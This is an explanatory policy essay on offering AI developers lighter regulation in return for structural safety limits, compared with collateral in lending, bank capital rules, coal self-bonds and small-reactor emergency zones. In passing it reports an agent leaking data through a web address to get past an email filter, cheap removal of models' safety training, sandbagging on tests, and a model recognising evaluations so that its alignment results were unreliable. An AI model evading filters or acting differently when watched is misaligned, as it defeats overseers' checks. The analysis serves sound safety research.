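# Lighter AI regulation in exchange for verifiable structural safety properties

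## What it means to earn lighter rules through structure

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would exempt developers from some legal duties if they show that the way a system is built prevents it from causing a particular kind of harm. For instance, the system might run without an internet connection, or a person might have to approve each of its actions. The idea resembles secured lending, where collateral lets a lender watch the borrower less closely. Some AI bills and laws already contain exemptions that roughly follow this approach.

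A developer might sell the same AI model in two products. The first is a writing assistant that runs on a machine inside a hospital's network and can only receive text from staff and return drafts of letters and notes. The second is an agent that browses the internet and pays for things from an account its customer has opened for it. Any skill the model has at breaking into computers is present in both products. Should the developer owe the same tests, reports and audits for each?

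Agents that can spend money already exist. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The hospital's assistant could show equally poor judgement, but a member of staff would have to act on its draft before it had any effect. Agents have also acted outside retail. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a US State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

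### Models, agents and scaffolding

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and gets most of its abilities from training on data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and developers use it to add skills and to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" only for a model together with the other parts that make it usable, such as a chat window or a content filter.

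A model's scaffolding is the software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in repeated steps. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, divides scaffolding into a fixed text that frames the task, code that reads the model's output and passes tool requests to the right program, code that extracts the answer, and supporting infrastructure. The code that handles tool requests matters here because a language model only produces text. It can "send an email" only because ordinary software reads that text, recognises the request and sends the email.

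*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan towards a goal, work through a task of several steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how little a human has to take part, and "agency" for what the system can perceive and affect through its tools and data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. The hospital assistant has little autonomy or agency, but its developer could increase either without changing the weights. Adding a second search tool would change little, while adding a payment account would let the assistant bring about outcomes it could not reach before.

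### Structural and behavioural properties

A structural property is a fact about how a system is built, hosted or connected that limits what it can do, whatever it tries to do. A behavioural property is a fact about how a system tends to act, which people learn from tests or observation. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, uses the same idea of structure. It requires its limits to hold whatever state the reasoning component is in, even if the model is mistaken or an attacker has taken it over.

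A missing network connection is the plainest structural property, but it has to be worded carefully. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that can send email, query databases and browse the web, with a filter on its outgoing email. The agent fetches sensitive data, writes it into a web address and leaks it by opening the page. All email still passes through the filter, but the useful property would have been that no route leads out of the network, which was false of this system.

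A trained refusal is behavioural. The model declines to help with a weapon, but the ability to help may still be in the weights, and people have restored it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes several experiments that show this. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another did similar damage with only about a hundred examples. A third team removed the protections from a model whose weights were private, using the developer's own fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore does not turn a refusal into a structural property. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, but they classify refusals differently. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough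 for a stated use. They group disabled tools and networks with trained refusals as "capability-limited" claims, then call the disabled tools "control-based" and the refusals "intrinsic". They describe intrinsic properties as making unsafe actions infeasible, which seems too strong a description of refusals, given that one team removed them for less than $200.

Experts disagree about how to classify output filters. Lee and colleagues count a refusal as control-based if a filter outside the model enforces it, while McCann classes content filters as behavioural methods because no finite set of rules captures what "harmful" means in ordinary language. Each is partly right. The system's structure forces every output through the filter, but only testing can show how reliably the filter recognises harmful ones. A filter that blocks every message to an address not on a fixed list avoids this uncertainty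 because list membership is unambiguous.

A "compute cap" can limit the computation used by a running agent or the computation used to train a model. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) gives an example of the first kind, a $5 budget that an external monitor enforces by ending or rerouting the run. This cap is structural, but it limits how much the agent does without restricting what kinds of action it takes, and an action that uses little computation can do a lot of damage. A training cap is a fact about the model's history, which roughly predicts how capable the model will be but doesn't prevent it from doing anything. The prediction is also getting worse because, as Bengio and colleagues report, gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training.

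For the purpose of granting relief, a model's lack of a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, belongs with the behavioural properties. Nobody can yet reliably confirm from the weights that a model lacks an ability, even though a model that lacks it will fail whatever it tries. The evidence comes from tests, and a model may perform below its real ability on a test (researchers call this sandbagging) or gain the missing ability later from fine-tuning or better scaffolding. By contrast, a chess program that can output only legal moves has a structural limit, because an inspector can find that limit in the code.

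### What a developer can receive in return

Regulatory relief is any reduction in legal duties or liability. Its legal forms differ most in what happens if the structural claim turns out to be false.

| Form | What the developer gains | What typically follows if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from scope | The law does not apply to the system | The regulator may never find out, having had no reason to look |
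| Exemption | The law applies, but certain duties fall away | The duties return, and the developer may have breached them already |
| Safe harbour | Protection from a stricter duty or liability while the developer meets stated conditions | The protection fails and the ordinary rule governs the case |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise | A regulator or claimant has to produce the proof |
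| Temporary waiver | The regulator suspends a duty for a set period | The regulator ends the waiver or declines to renew it |
| Lower tier | The system carries a shorter list of duties | The regulator moves the system up a tier |

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law with tiers, assigns them mainly by purpose. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems: safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for one of eight listed fields, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under such a scheme, a text-only drafting tool in a listed field can carry more duties than an agent with a payment account in an unlisted one. That may be sensible, since a biased draft in a court case is a serious matter, but removing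 a system's internet connection does not by itself move it to a lower tier.

The term "sandbox", which comes up with temporary waivers, has two meanings. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised legal programme for trying out products, while sandboxed deployment means running a system inside a technical boundary that limits its access to networks, data and tools. A product can be in either, both or neither. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares the evidence that various test environments yield. It finds that a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, which cannot by themselves validate a system technically or assure its safety in use. Admission to a regulatory sandbox therefore does not prove that a product has a structural property. It may not bring much regulatory relief either. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) contrasts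 programmes that relax rules, as in the EU energy sector, with those under the AI Act, where other laws still apply and authorities can enforce them against participants, apart from a narrow exception for processing personal data.

Much of the relief that firms can get today rewards procedure, such as following a standard or publishing a safety plan. The duties themselves are often procedural too. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how procedural relief arises almost by accident. A regulator publishes guidance, and its enforcement policy states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance only has to correct the failure going forward. A strict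 duty to achieve a result then becomes something like a duty of due diligence.

Good procedure can reduce harms that technical boundaries don't address, so there may be sound reasons to reward it, but they differ from the reasons for rewarding structural safety. The developer of the payment agent can publish an excellent safety plan and follow it exactly, and the agent will still have access to the payment account.

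### The argument in five premises

The case for relief on structural grounds needs all of the following:

1. Full oversight is costly.
2. The structure blocks the route to the harm that the rule targets.
3. The structure is easier to verify than behaviour.
4. The structure stays in place after the regulator grants relief.
5. The offer of relief does not itself spoil the first four premises.

If these conditions all hold, a regulator can lighten the duties aimed at that harm and lose little protection against it. This does not justify lightening duties aimed at other harms.

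Few people would dispute that full oversight is costly (premise 1). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what thorough outside scrutiny of a leading AI company would require: access to model internals, training processes and governance records, interviews with staff, independent experts, and continued monitoring between in-depth assessments. They support such audits, so they have little reason to exaggerate the burden. It is less obvious how much of that cost lighter rules would save. In the two-product example, the developer has to examine the model thoroughly anyway because it also sells the agent, so lighter rules for the hospital assistant would save only the work specific to that product. A developer that sold only the hospital assistant would save far more.

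Whether the structure blocks the route to harm (premise 2) depends on the harm. The hospital assistant cannot attack a bank's computers if it has no way out of the network, but it can still put the wrong dose in a discharge letter, because that mistake leaves by the same route as its useful work. McCann, a strong advocate of structural control who writes for the company Mashin, concedes this limit. His framework governs actions such as database writes and messages, but leaves the content of a model's output to other methods. It also enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

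McCann offers a mathematical argument about ease of verification (premise 3). Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as "never breaks the policy". McCann avoids this limit by allowing programs only to issue requests in a fixed format, such as "send this message to this address", which a separate gate then carries out or refuses. The gate checks the request and never has to predict what the program will do. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) makes the related claim that deterministic checks can establish a system's structural integrity but not that its outputs are safe in meaning.

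The theorem supports the premise less than it may appear to. A regulator does not need a method that works for every possible program, only one that is likely to work on the system under review, and McCann accepts that layers of ordinary safeguards make many systems safe enough. A better argument is that behavioural tests can be unreliable in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's Claude 4.6, which remarked on being under evaluation so often that Apollo Research, which tested it, concluded the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. By contrast, a structural safeguard such as the absence of a cable stays in place after an inspection unless somebody plugs one in.

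The argument also needs the structure to last (premise 4), because somebody may well alter it later. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model and the software around it. Lee and colleagues add that many products depend on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. Structural limits hold up better than behavioural findings after such an update, because replacing the model on a disconnected machine does not connect the machine. They hold up no better when someone adds a new tool, which can undo the limit in an afternoon. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which proposes formal limits on what agents may do, acknowledges that such limits cannot prevent direct tampering with the environment that runs them. So if software alone forms the boundary, the claim that it holds "whatever the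 system tries" becomes harder to defend as models get better at attacking software.

The offer of relief could undermine any of the other premises (premise 5). A developer with something to gain may move a risky function to a route that the condition does not name, or restore a connection after an inspection. Checking for such moves also costs money, possibly as much as relief was supposed to save on oversight. Systems that developers isolated for their own reasons provide little evidence on this point, because those developers had no exemption to win.

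### The case for and against

To supporters, it can seem wasteful to make the developer of a disconnected drafting tool prove at length that the tool will not attack outside computers, when a short inspection could settle the matter and free experts to examine the payment agent. Supporters can also argue from incentives. Under uniform duties, a developer who removes the internet connection gives up features that customers want and saves nothing on compliance. Lighter rules would reward the safer design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. It does not propose this particular incentive, but lighter rules would fill the gap it describes.

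Critics reply that a structural condition can only cover routes to harm that somebody has already thought of, while full oversight also catches harms nobody foresaw. Their best example is a recent one from the same document, which records that chatbots have been involved in suicides and other incidents among psychologically vulnerable people, sometimes by confirming and encouraging harmful beliefs. These harms arose through conversation, so a legislator worried about agents acting online would have classed a text-only chatbot as the safe design. That legislator might then have excused its developer from the broad, exploratory testing that the document now recommends for finding risks that developers don't know about.

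A rough inequality shows where the two sides part. Let *S* be the cost of the oversight that relief removes and *V* the cost of checking the structure. Let *f* be the probability that the structural claim is false or stops being true, *D* the damage that full oversight would have prevented in that event, and *U* the expected damage from unforeseen harms that it would have caught along the way. Relief is then worth granting when

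*S* − *V* > *f* × *D* + *U*.

Supporters argue that *S* is large and that a well-chosen structure keeps *f* small. Critics can accept both points and still oppose lighter rules, because *U*, the harms that nobody has listed, counts against them. The form of relief affects the size of *U*. An exclusion from scope removes every duty, including those that reveal unexpected harms. A narrow exemption could drop the tests for attacks on outside computers but still require the hospital assistant's developer to report incidents, which takes little work until something goes wrong.

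## How collateral replaces oversight in finance, and when it fails

A lender who worries about repayment can investigate the borrower or hold something valuable of theirs as collateral until the loan is paid off. Most lenders do some of both. Economists have long asked how far collateral can replace investigation, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 gave them new evidence.

### How a secured loan works

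The oldest form of lending against collateral is the pawnshop. *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* (Holmstrom, 2015) traces it back to China around 650 AD. A borrower hands the pawnbroker a watch, takes a loan for less than the watch would probably sell for, and gets it back on repaying. They never have to agree on what the watch is worth, because the pawnbroker only needs a figure that a sale would safely exceed, and can lend without learning much about the borrower.

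Large financial firms borrow trillions of dollars in the same way. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, the borrower sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a loan with the bonds as collateral, and it has four steps:

1. The borrower pledges the bonds by handing them to the lender or to a custodian.
2. The lender applies a haircut, a percentage that it deducts from the bonds' market value. With a 5% haircut, a loan of $100 million needs $100m ÷ 0.95 = $105.3 million of bonds.
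3. The lender revalues the bonds, commonly every day, and makes a margin call if they have fallen. After a 3% fall the bonds are worth $102.1 million and support a loan of only $97 million, so the borrower has to repay $3 million or add about $3.2 million of bonds.
4. If the borrower defaults, the lender seizes the bonds and keeps or sells them.

Suppose the bonds fall by 20% before the lender can make a margin call, and the borrower defaults. The lender sells the bonds for $84.2 million and loses about $15.8 million. In general, if *h* is the haircut and *d* is the fall in value, the lender loses a share of the loan equal to 1 − (1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*), or nothing if the haircut is at least as large as the fall. A 20% haircut would have required $125 million of bonds and covered the loan exactly.

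The lender loses money only if the borrower defaults and the collateral falls too far in value to cover the debt, and the protection is strongest when those two events have separate causes. If a default has a 2% chance and a large enough fall has a 5% chance, and the two are independent, the lender suffers a loss one time in a thousand. If whatever causes the default also causes the fall, the chance of a loss rises to 2%, twenty times as high. Bankers call this link between default and falling collateral wrong-way risk.

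### What collateral does to scrutiny

A lender with enough collateral may stop assessing the borrower. Manove, Padilla and Pagano (2001), in *Collateral vs. Project Screening*, call such lenders "lazy banks". In their model, a bank can pay to find out whether a project is good or bad, while entrepreneurs know only their own odds of having a good one. A bank that holds full collateral never pays for this screening, because a default costs it nothing. Collateral can replace screening for the bank but not for society, because screening stops bad projects from going ahead, while collateral only moves wealth from the borrower to the bank after a project has failed.

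It is less obvious why a good borrower would agree to this, since screening would protect the borrower too. In a simple example, each project costs $100,000, a bad one returns nothing, and screening costs $4,000. Half the entrepreneurs have a 95% chance of a good project, the other half have a 40% chance, and the bank cannot tell them apart. If the bank screens everyone, it has to recover the whole cost from the projects it funds, which comes to about $5,900 each. A strong entrepreneur has a 95% chance of being funded and paying this, so the expected cost is about $5,600. An entrepreneur who posts full collateral avoids screening but expects to lose $5,000 on bad projects. That is cheaper for the strong entrepreneur but wasteful overall, because $4,000 of screening would have prevented the $5,000 expected loss.

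A developer with a fairly safe AI system could face the same choice. It would rather accept a structural limit than pay for oversight designed for less safe systems, but if the skipped tests would have found something, the developer would save more than the public would. In the model, the problem disappears when a single bank has a monopoly, because that bank keeps all the gains from screening well. A regulator is also a monopolist, but it doesn't share in the profits from safe products, so its monopoly probably wouldn't solve the problem.

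The evidence for the lazy-bank theory, which holds that collateral leads banks to screen borrowers less, is mixed at best. Argentiero (2009) compared Italian provinces, measuring screening by the number of bank employees per unit of credit, and found that collateral rose with screening, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But staff numbers are a crude measure, because provinces with many small loans might need both more staff and more collateral. In Biswas's (2023) model, collateral can either replace screening or encourage it.

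Rajan and Winton (1995), in *Covenants and Collateral as Incentives to Monitor*, explain how collateral could encourage a lender to monitor a borrower. A lender who is one of several creditors has a weak reason to monitor, since the others share the benefit. Loan contracts can strengthen that reason. A covenant is a promise by the borrower, such as keeping total debt below a set level, and a breach lets the lender demand early repayment. A right to take collateral later lets the lender move ahead of the other creditors when the borrower gets into trouble. Both rights help only a lender who monitors closely enough to use them. On this theory, a regulator's right to withdraw regulatory relief does little unless the regulator keeps enough staff to notice a breach.

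In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020) argue nearly the opposite, that short-term lending works best when nobody has a reason to investigate the collateral. Suppose a debt of $100 is backed by collateral that will turn out to be worth either $120 or $160. The debt pays $100 in both cases, so a buyer gains nothing by investigating. Then bad news arrives, and the collateral will be worth either $60 or $120 with equal probability. The debt will now pay either $60 or $100, so its fair price is $80. A buyer who learns the collateral's value first can refuse the bad debt and save $20 half the time, which makes the information worth $10. If investigating costs $3, the buyer will do it. Suspecting this, the seller can either shrink the deal until investigating no longer pays or risk having no deal. Either way, trade shrinks suddenly after a long quiet period.

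Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez argue in *Collateral Crises* that the quiet period itself does damage. Firms with poor collateral can borrow because nobody checks it, so lending and output grow. Meanwhile, lenders' information about their counterparties slowly goes out of date, and a small shock can then set off a crisis. In slides on the same subject, Holmstrom called this an "unpleasant trade-off", in which relying on debt and mechanical rules makes good times easier but hides risk and makes a crisis more costly.

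### Repo haircuts in 2007 and 2008

The crisis put these ideas to the test. Before it, banks had bundled mortgages and other loans into pools and sold bonds that paid out from each pool. Borrowers then pledged many of these bonds in repo. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, obtained records of haircuts from large financial firms. They found an average haircut of zero in early 2007 and nearly 50% at the peak in late 2008. The averages over longer periods show how much depended on the type of collateral:

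| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds rated AA to AAA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Bonds backed by car, credit card and student loans, rated A to AAA | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Bonds backed by mortgages, rated AA to AAA | 0.0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Bonds that repackage other such bonds (CDOs), rated AA to AAA | 0.0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| Subprime bonds and those without a market price | 0.0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |
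| Average of all nine classes in the study | 0.0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |

Lenders had treated a corporate bond and a highly rated CDO as equally good collateral. Eighteen months later they wanted a cushion, or haircut, of more than half the CDO's value. They stopped lending against some classes entirely, which amounts to a haircut of 100%.

A higher haircut hurts a borrower even if the borrower's business hasn't changed. The $105.3 million of bonds that supported a $100 million loan at a 5% haircut support only $84.2 million at 20%, so the borrower has to raise $15.8 million at once. Gorton and Metrick calculate that in a $10 trillion market that started with no haircuts, an average haircut of 20% would leave banks $2 trillion short. Banks that sell bonds to fill the gap push down prices, which gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again.

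How widely this happened is in dispute. Gorton and Metrick weight their nine classes equally because nobody has data on how much of each served as collateral, so a class that backed little lending counts as much as one that backed a lot. ICMA, the trade association for the international bond market, says their model has "fundamental flaws" in its calibration. It also objects to the policies the work inspired, including minimum haircuts, which would cost its members money. *Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) provides stronger counter-evidence, using confidential data on tri-party repo, a major part of the market in which a third firm handles the collateral. It finds that haircuts and funding there stayed surprisingly stable for most borrowers, and concludes that no system-wide run occurred.

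Lehman Brothers was an exception. Its tri-party funding fell rapidly in the days before its bankruptcy while its haircuts stayed roughly flat, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Lenders stopped lending once a firm looked too risky, rather than asking for more collateral.

The way lenders treated Lehman casts doubt on the idea that collateral replaces oversight. If they had trusted the bonds they held as collateral, they would have had little reason to care whether Lehman survived. They apparently didn't want to have to sell the bonds in a panic, so they all went back to judging the borrower at the same time. Regulators could end up doing the same. If a common type of software boundary turned out to be breakable, every developer given lighter regulation because of it would need full oversight in the same week, from a regulator staffed on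 the assumption that most of them wouldn't.

### Two regulatory versions

US bank regulators offer small banks a trade that closely resembles structural relief. A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the ordinary rules, a bank weights each asset by its risk (zero for US government bonds, 50% for many home mortgages, 100% for most business loans) and compares its capital with the weighted total. A bank that opts into the community bank leverage ratio divides its capital by its total assets, without weights. If the result is high enough, it doesn't have to calculate the risk-weighted ratios.

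In April 2026 the regulators lowered the required ratio from 9% to 8%. Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026) explains that the framework is open to qualifying banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A qualifying bank with $1 billion in assets now needs about $80 million of capital to use it, down from $90 million. RegAlert's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) puts the number of newly eligible banks at about 477. These banks may not all use the framework, because it is optional and many eligible banks have stayed with the ordinary rules.

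The trade is fairly sound because meeting the simple capital requirement nearly guarantees meeting the risk-weighted one. If a bank's risk-weighted assets are no larger than its total assets, capital equal to 8% of the total is at least 8% of the risk-weighted figure too. Loan commitments and other exposures outside the balance sheet could push risk-weighted assets above total assets, so the framework limits these exposures to 25% of total assets. It also limits trading assets to 5%. The ratio is harder to manipulate than the internal risk models that some large banks have skewed in their own favour. Examiners still visit the bank, which is excused only from the risk-weighted calculations.

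But regulators have loosened the condition over time. Congress let them choose a ratio between 8% and 10%, and they have now chosen 8%. They also doubled the grace period. A bank that stops meeting the criteria can now remain in the framework for four quarters in a row, up to eight quarters in any five years (OCC, 2026). A bank could therefore fall short 40% of the time and keep its relief. The FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* presents the changes as giving community banks flexibility and reducing their regulatory burden. Both are reasonable aims, but AI developers who narrowly miss a structural condition could make the same arguments.

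Since 1977, US federal law has required coal mining companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they dig, so that the public doesn't pay if a company fails. Most companies buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay, or deposit assets. The law also let states accept a self-bond, the company's own promise to pay. A company could qualify by showing, for instance, a net worth of at least $10 million and debts of no more than 2.5 times its net worth. Self-bonding saved companies the insurer's premium, but the promise was good only while the company stayed financially healthy, when it would have restored the land anyway.

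Then the coal market collapsed, and Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion of self-bonds. Wyoming had told Alpha in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to find a substitute, but by then few insurers would have wanted the business. The state held about $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and settled for a priority claim of $61 million, or 15 cents on the dollar. The self-bonds would have been nearly useless if the mines had closed. Wyoming avoided a large bill at the time because the mines kept operating and outside guarantees largely replaced the self-bonds as the companies left bankruptcy.

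### Five tests of good collateral

These cases suggest five tests of whether collateral deserves a lender's trust. Each has a counterpart for a structural property of an AI system.

| Good collateral | A good structural property |
|---|---|
| The lender can observe its value. | An outsider can establish that the property holds without trusting the developer or predicting the model's behaviour. |
| Someone other than the borrower controls it. | The developer cannot remove the limit on its own. |
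| The lender can enforce its claim. | The regulator can act at once if the property lapses. |
| It does not fail together with the borrower. | The limit still holds when the model misbehaves. |
| The lender revalues it regularly. | Someone checks the property again whenever the system changes. |

The hospital's drafting assistant is easy to inspect, because the hospital's engineers can trace every connection out of its network. A claim that the underlying model lacks a dangerous ability is hard to verify, because it rests on behavioural tests. Claims that depend on other claims are also hard to verify. Holmstrom notes that when one debt serves as collateral for another, the underlying value becomes harder to discover. Similarly, a developer may rely on a cloud company's certificate, which relies on a chip maker's statement about its hardware, and the inspector sees only the outermost document.

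The hospital runs its own network, so the developer can't open a connection alone. But the hospital is also a customer, and its staff may ask for web search next year. A custodian with nothing to gain from a looser limit would be better. Custody also has risks. Early pawnshop customers worried that the pawnbroker would sell or lose their goods. According to Holmstrom, this may be why Chinese pawnbrokers were Buddhist monks, whom people trusted not to run off with the goods. An AI developer that gives an outsider control over part of its system will want similar assurance about leaks and outages.

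Repo lenders have unusually strong enforcement rights. US bankruptcy law normally freezes creditors' claims, but Gorton and Metrick explain that repo is exempt, so the lender can keep the bonds immediately. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be to restore the full duties the moment a structural claim fails. That may not be enough, because a developer that has skipped two years of tests cannot complete them in a week. The regulator would also need the power to pause the system in the meantime. Wyoming's 90-day notice to Alpha shows that a right to demand a substitute is of little use when nobody will supply one.

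The requirement that the protection and the borrower not fail together is probably the hardest for AI systems to meet. Self-bonds failed it completely. An AI system that relies on a second copy of the model to approve the first copy's actions fails it in much the same way, because a message that fools one copy may well fool the other. A software boundary has a similar weakness, since a more capable model is more likely to break out and can do more damage afterwards. Physically disconnecting the system by leaving out a cable avoids both problems.

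Collateral needs regular revaluation because information about it slowly goes out of date, as Gorton and Ordonez describe. The market reprices bonds every day at almost no cost, but no market does this for a sandbox, so someone has to pay for each new inspection. A regulator could reasonably require one after every change to the system's tools, permissions or hosting. The regulator could also apply something like a haircut. If an inspector is fairly confident that a system has no route to the internet, the regulator might drop most of the tests for online attacks and keep a few in case the inspector is wrong.

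### Where the analogy breaks down

Collateral pays for a loss after it happens, while a structural limit is supposed to prevent the loss. Structure is better in this respect, since money can't undo a death or a leaked medical record. But collateral tends to fail only partially. The lender in the worked example still recovered 84% of the loan, whereas one forgotten connection in an otherwise closed network may give an intruder access to everything. Collateral also gives borrowers a reason to behave, because they lose the asset if they default. A developer whose sandbox fails loses nothing automatically, so the deterrent has to come from fines or liability.

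A bank that takes poor collateral mostly risks its own money, whereas a regulator that accepts a poor structural claim risks harm to people who had no part in the deal. Dang and colleagues value ignorance in money markets, where collateral would ideally be too expensive to investigate, because traders who know equally little can deal quickly with one another. Ignorance has no such benefit for a regulator and only makes it less likely to find the problem.

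Governments could also take the analogy literally and require AI developers to pledge money. A developer might post a bond with a third party before releasing a system and forfeit it if the system causes a specified harm. If governments required insurance instead, an insurer would promise to pay for the harm and could charge less to cover a system without internet access. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the system because its own money would be at risk, unlike that of a bank whose loan is fully secured.

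Neither scheme works well for catastrophes. A developer that has pledged $1 billion, and has little else to lose, faces only 2% of the cost of a $50 billion disaster, so the pledge gives it far too little reason to prevent one. A larger pledge would exclude smaller firms, since tying up even $1 billion costs $50 million a year at 5% interest. Insurers can pool risks that strike customers separately, as house fires usually do, but a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. They would also have to set premiums for disasters that have never occurred.

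A smaller bond could back a structural condition directly. The developer would forfeit it if an inspector found that the promised limit was missing, even if no one had been harmed. The amount would then depend on what the developer could gain by cheating, which is much smaller than the cost of a disaster. If secretly restoring a connection would earn the developer $5 million, and inspectors would catch one such case in four, a bond of just over $20 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. If they would catch only one in a hundred, the bond would have to exceed $500 million, and few developers could post that much.

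## Industries that already relax rules for safe design

Some safety regulators already relax a requirement when a product's design rules out a particular way it could cause harm. There are examples in nuclear power, medical software, aviation and biology. They are evidence about regulation rather than about AI, because reactors and drones don't look for gaps in their own safeguards, whereas an AI system might.

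### Small reactors and the ten-mile zone

A serious reactor accident can release radioactive material that drifts downwind. US rules therefore normally require an emergency planning zone reaching about 10 miles from a nuclear plant, where authorities plan for evacuations and other protective measures. A second zone of about 50 miles deals with contaminated food and water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set these distances in 1980 for large reactors. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, and in some designs an accident would unfold more slowly.

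The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) lets developers of small and novel reactors calculate their own zone. The zone has to include any area where both of these hold:

1. The projected dose exceeds 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over 96 hours, given the likelihood of accidents, the amount released, the timing and the weather.
2. People need prompt protective measures that authorities have decided on in advance.

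One rem is about as much radiation as an American receives from natural sources in three years. The NRC presumes that the second condition holds unless the developer shows there would be time to assess the accident and warn people. As an example of enough time, it cites an older analysis of low-power testing, which allowed 10 hours between the start of an accident and a major release.

The relief is greatest when the calculated zone ends at the plant's boundary. According to the eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, the government's online text of the rule, the operator then doesn't have to estimate evacuation times or plan protective measures for the surrounding area. Local emergency services don't have to join radiological drills, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) doesn't evaluate the plans. The operator must still run its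 own drills and be able to recommend protective measures to outside authorities. The NRC estimated the net saving for itself and the industry at only $8 million to $15 million, probably because developers could already seek exemptions case by case.

The company NuScale has an approved method for calculating its zone. The NRC (2025) has also approved its US460 reactor design, which produces 77 megawatts per module. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022), a letter from the NRC's independent expert panel, explains the method. The developer lists possible accidents, including any sequence of failures that would damage the reactor core more often than once in 10 million years. It then finds the smallest distance at which doses stay within 1 rem for accidents that leave the containment (the sealed barrier around the reactor)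 intact, and within 200 rem for the most severe ones, in which radioactive material gets past it. A dose near 200 rem can cause radiation sickness, so a severe accident could still hurt people outside a zone that ends at the fence.

Earthquakes were the hardest issue to settle. NuScale first proposed to leave out any earthquake expected less than once in 100,000 years. NRC staff refused, because the original 10-mile zone accounted for severe accidents with large releases. The panel notes that earthquakes probably dominate the risk of this design, which makes sense because a design that prevents accidents with ordinary causes leaves extraordinary ones as most of the remaining risk. NuScale submitted a revised cut-off, which it keeps confidential, and the staff accepted it with conditions. The method applies only to NuScale's design at sites where the expected shaking stays within what the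 design can withstand. The developer must show this again for the plant as built before loading fuel. NuScale says the zone could end at the site boundary at a wide range of sites.

The main objections concern what happens if the calculation is wrong. NRC commissioner Baran collected them in his vote on the rule, *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001* (2023). Without a zone outside the fence, local responders would rely on their general disaster plans. FEMA doubted that they could coordinate a response to a radiological accident they had never rehearsed, and New Jersey and an association of state radiation officials agreed. Even the advisory committee, which supported NuScale's method, wanted FEMA to keep reviewing emergency plans regardless of the zone's size, because the new reactors had so little operating experience.

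NRC staff argued that authorities could block contaminated food without a planning zone, as they had done with spinach and eggs that carried dangerous bacteria. FEMA replied that in those cases the food had already gone on sale and people had died. Baran proposed that a commercial plant should get a site-boundary zone only if the NRC, FEMA and the host state all found in writing that outside responders could cope. The commission did not adopt his proposal.

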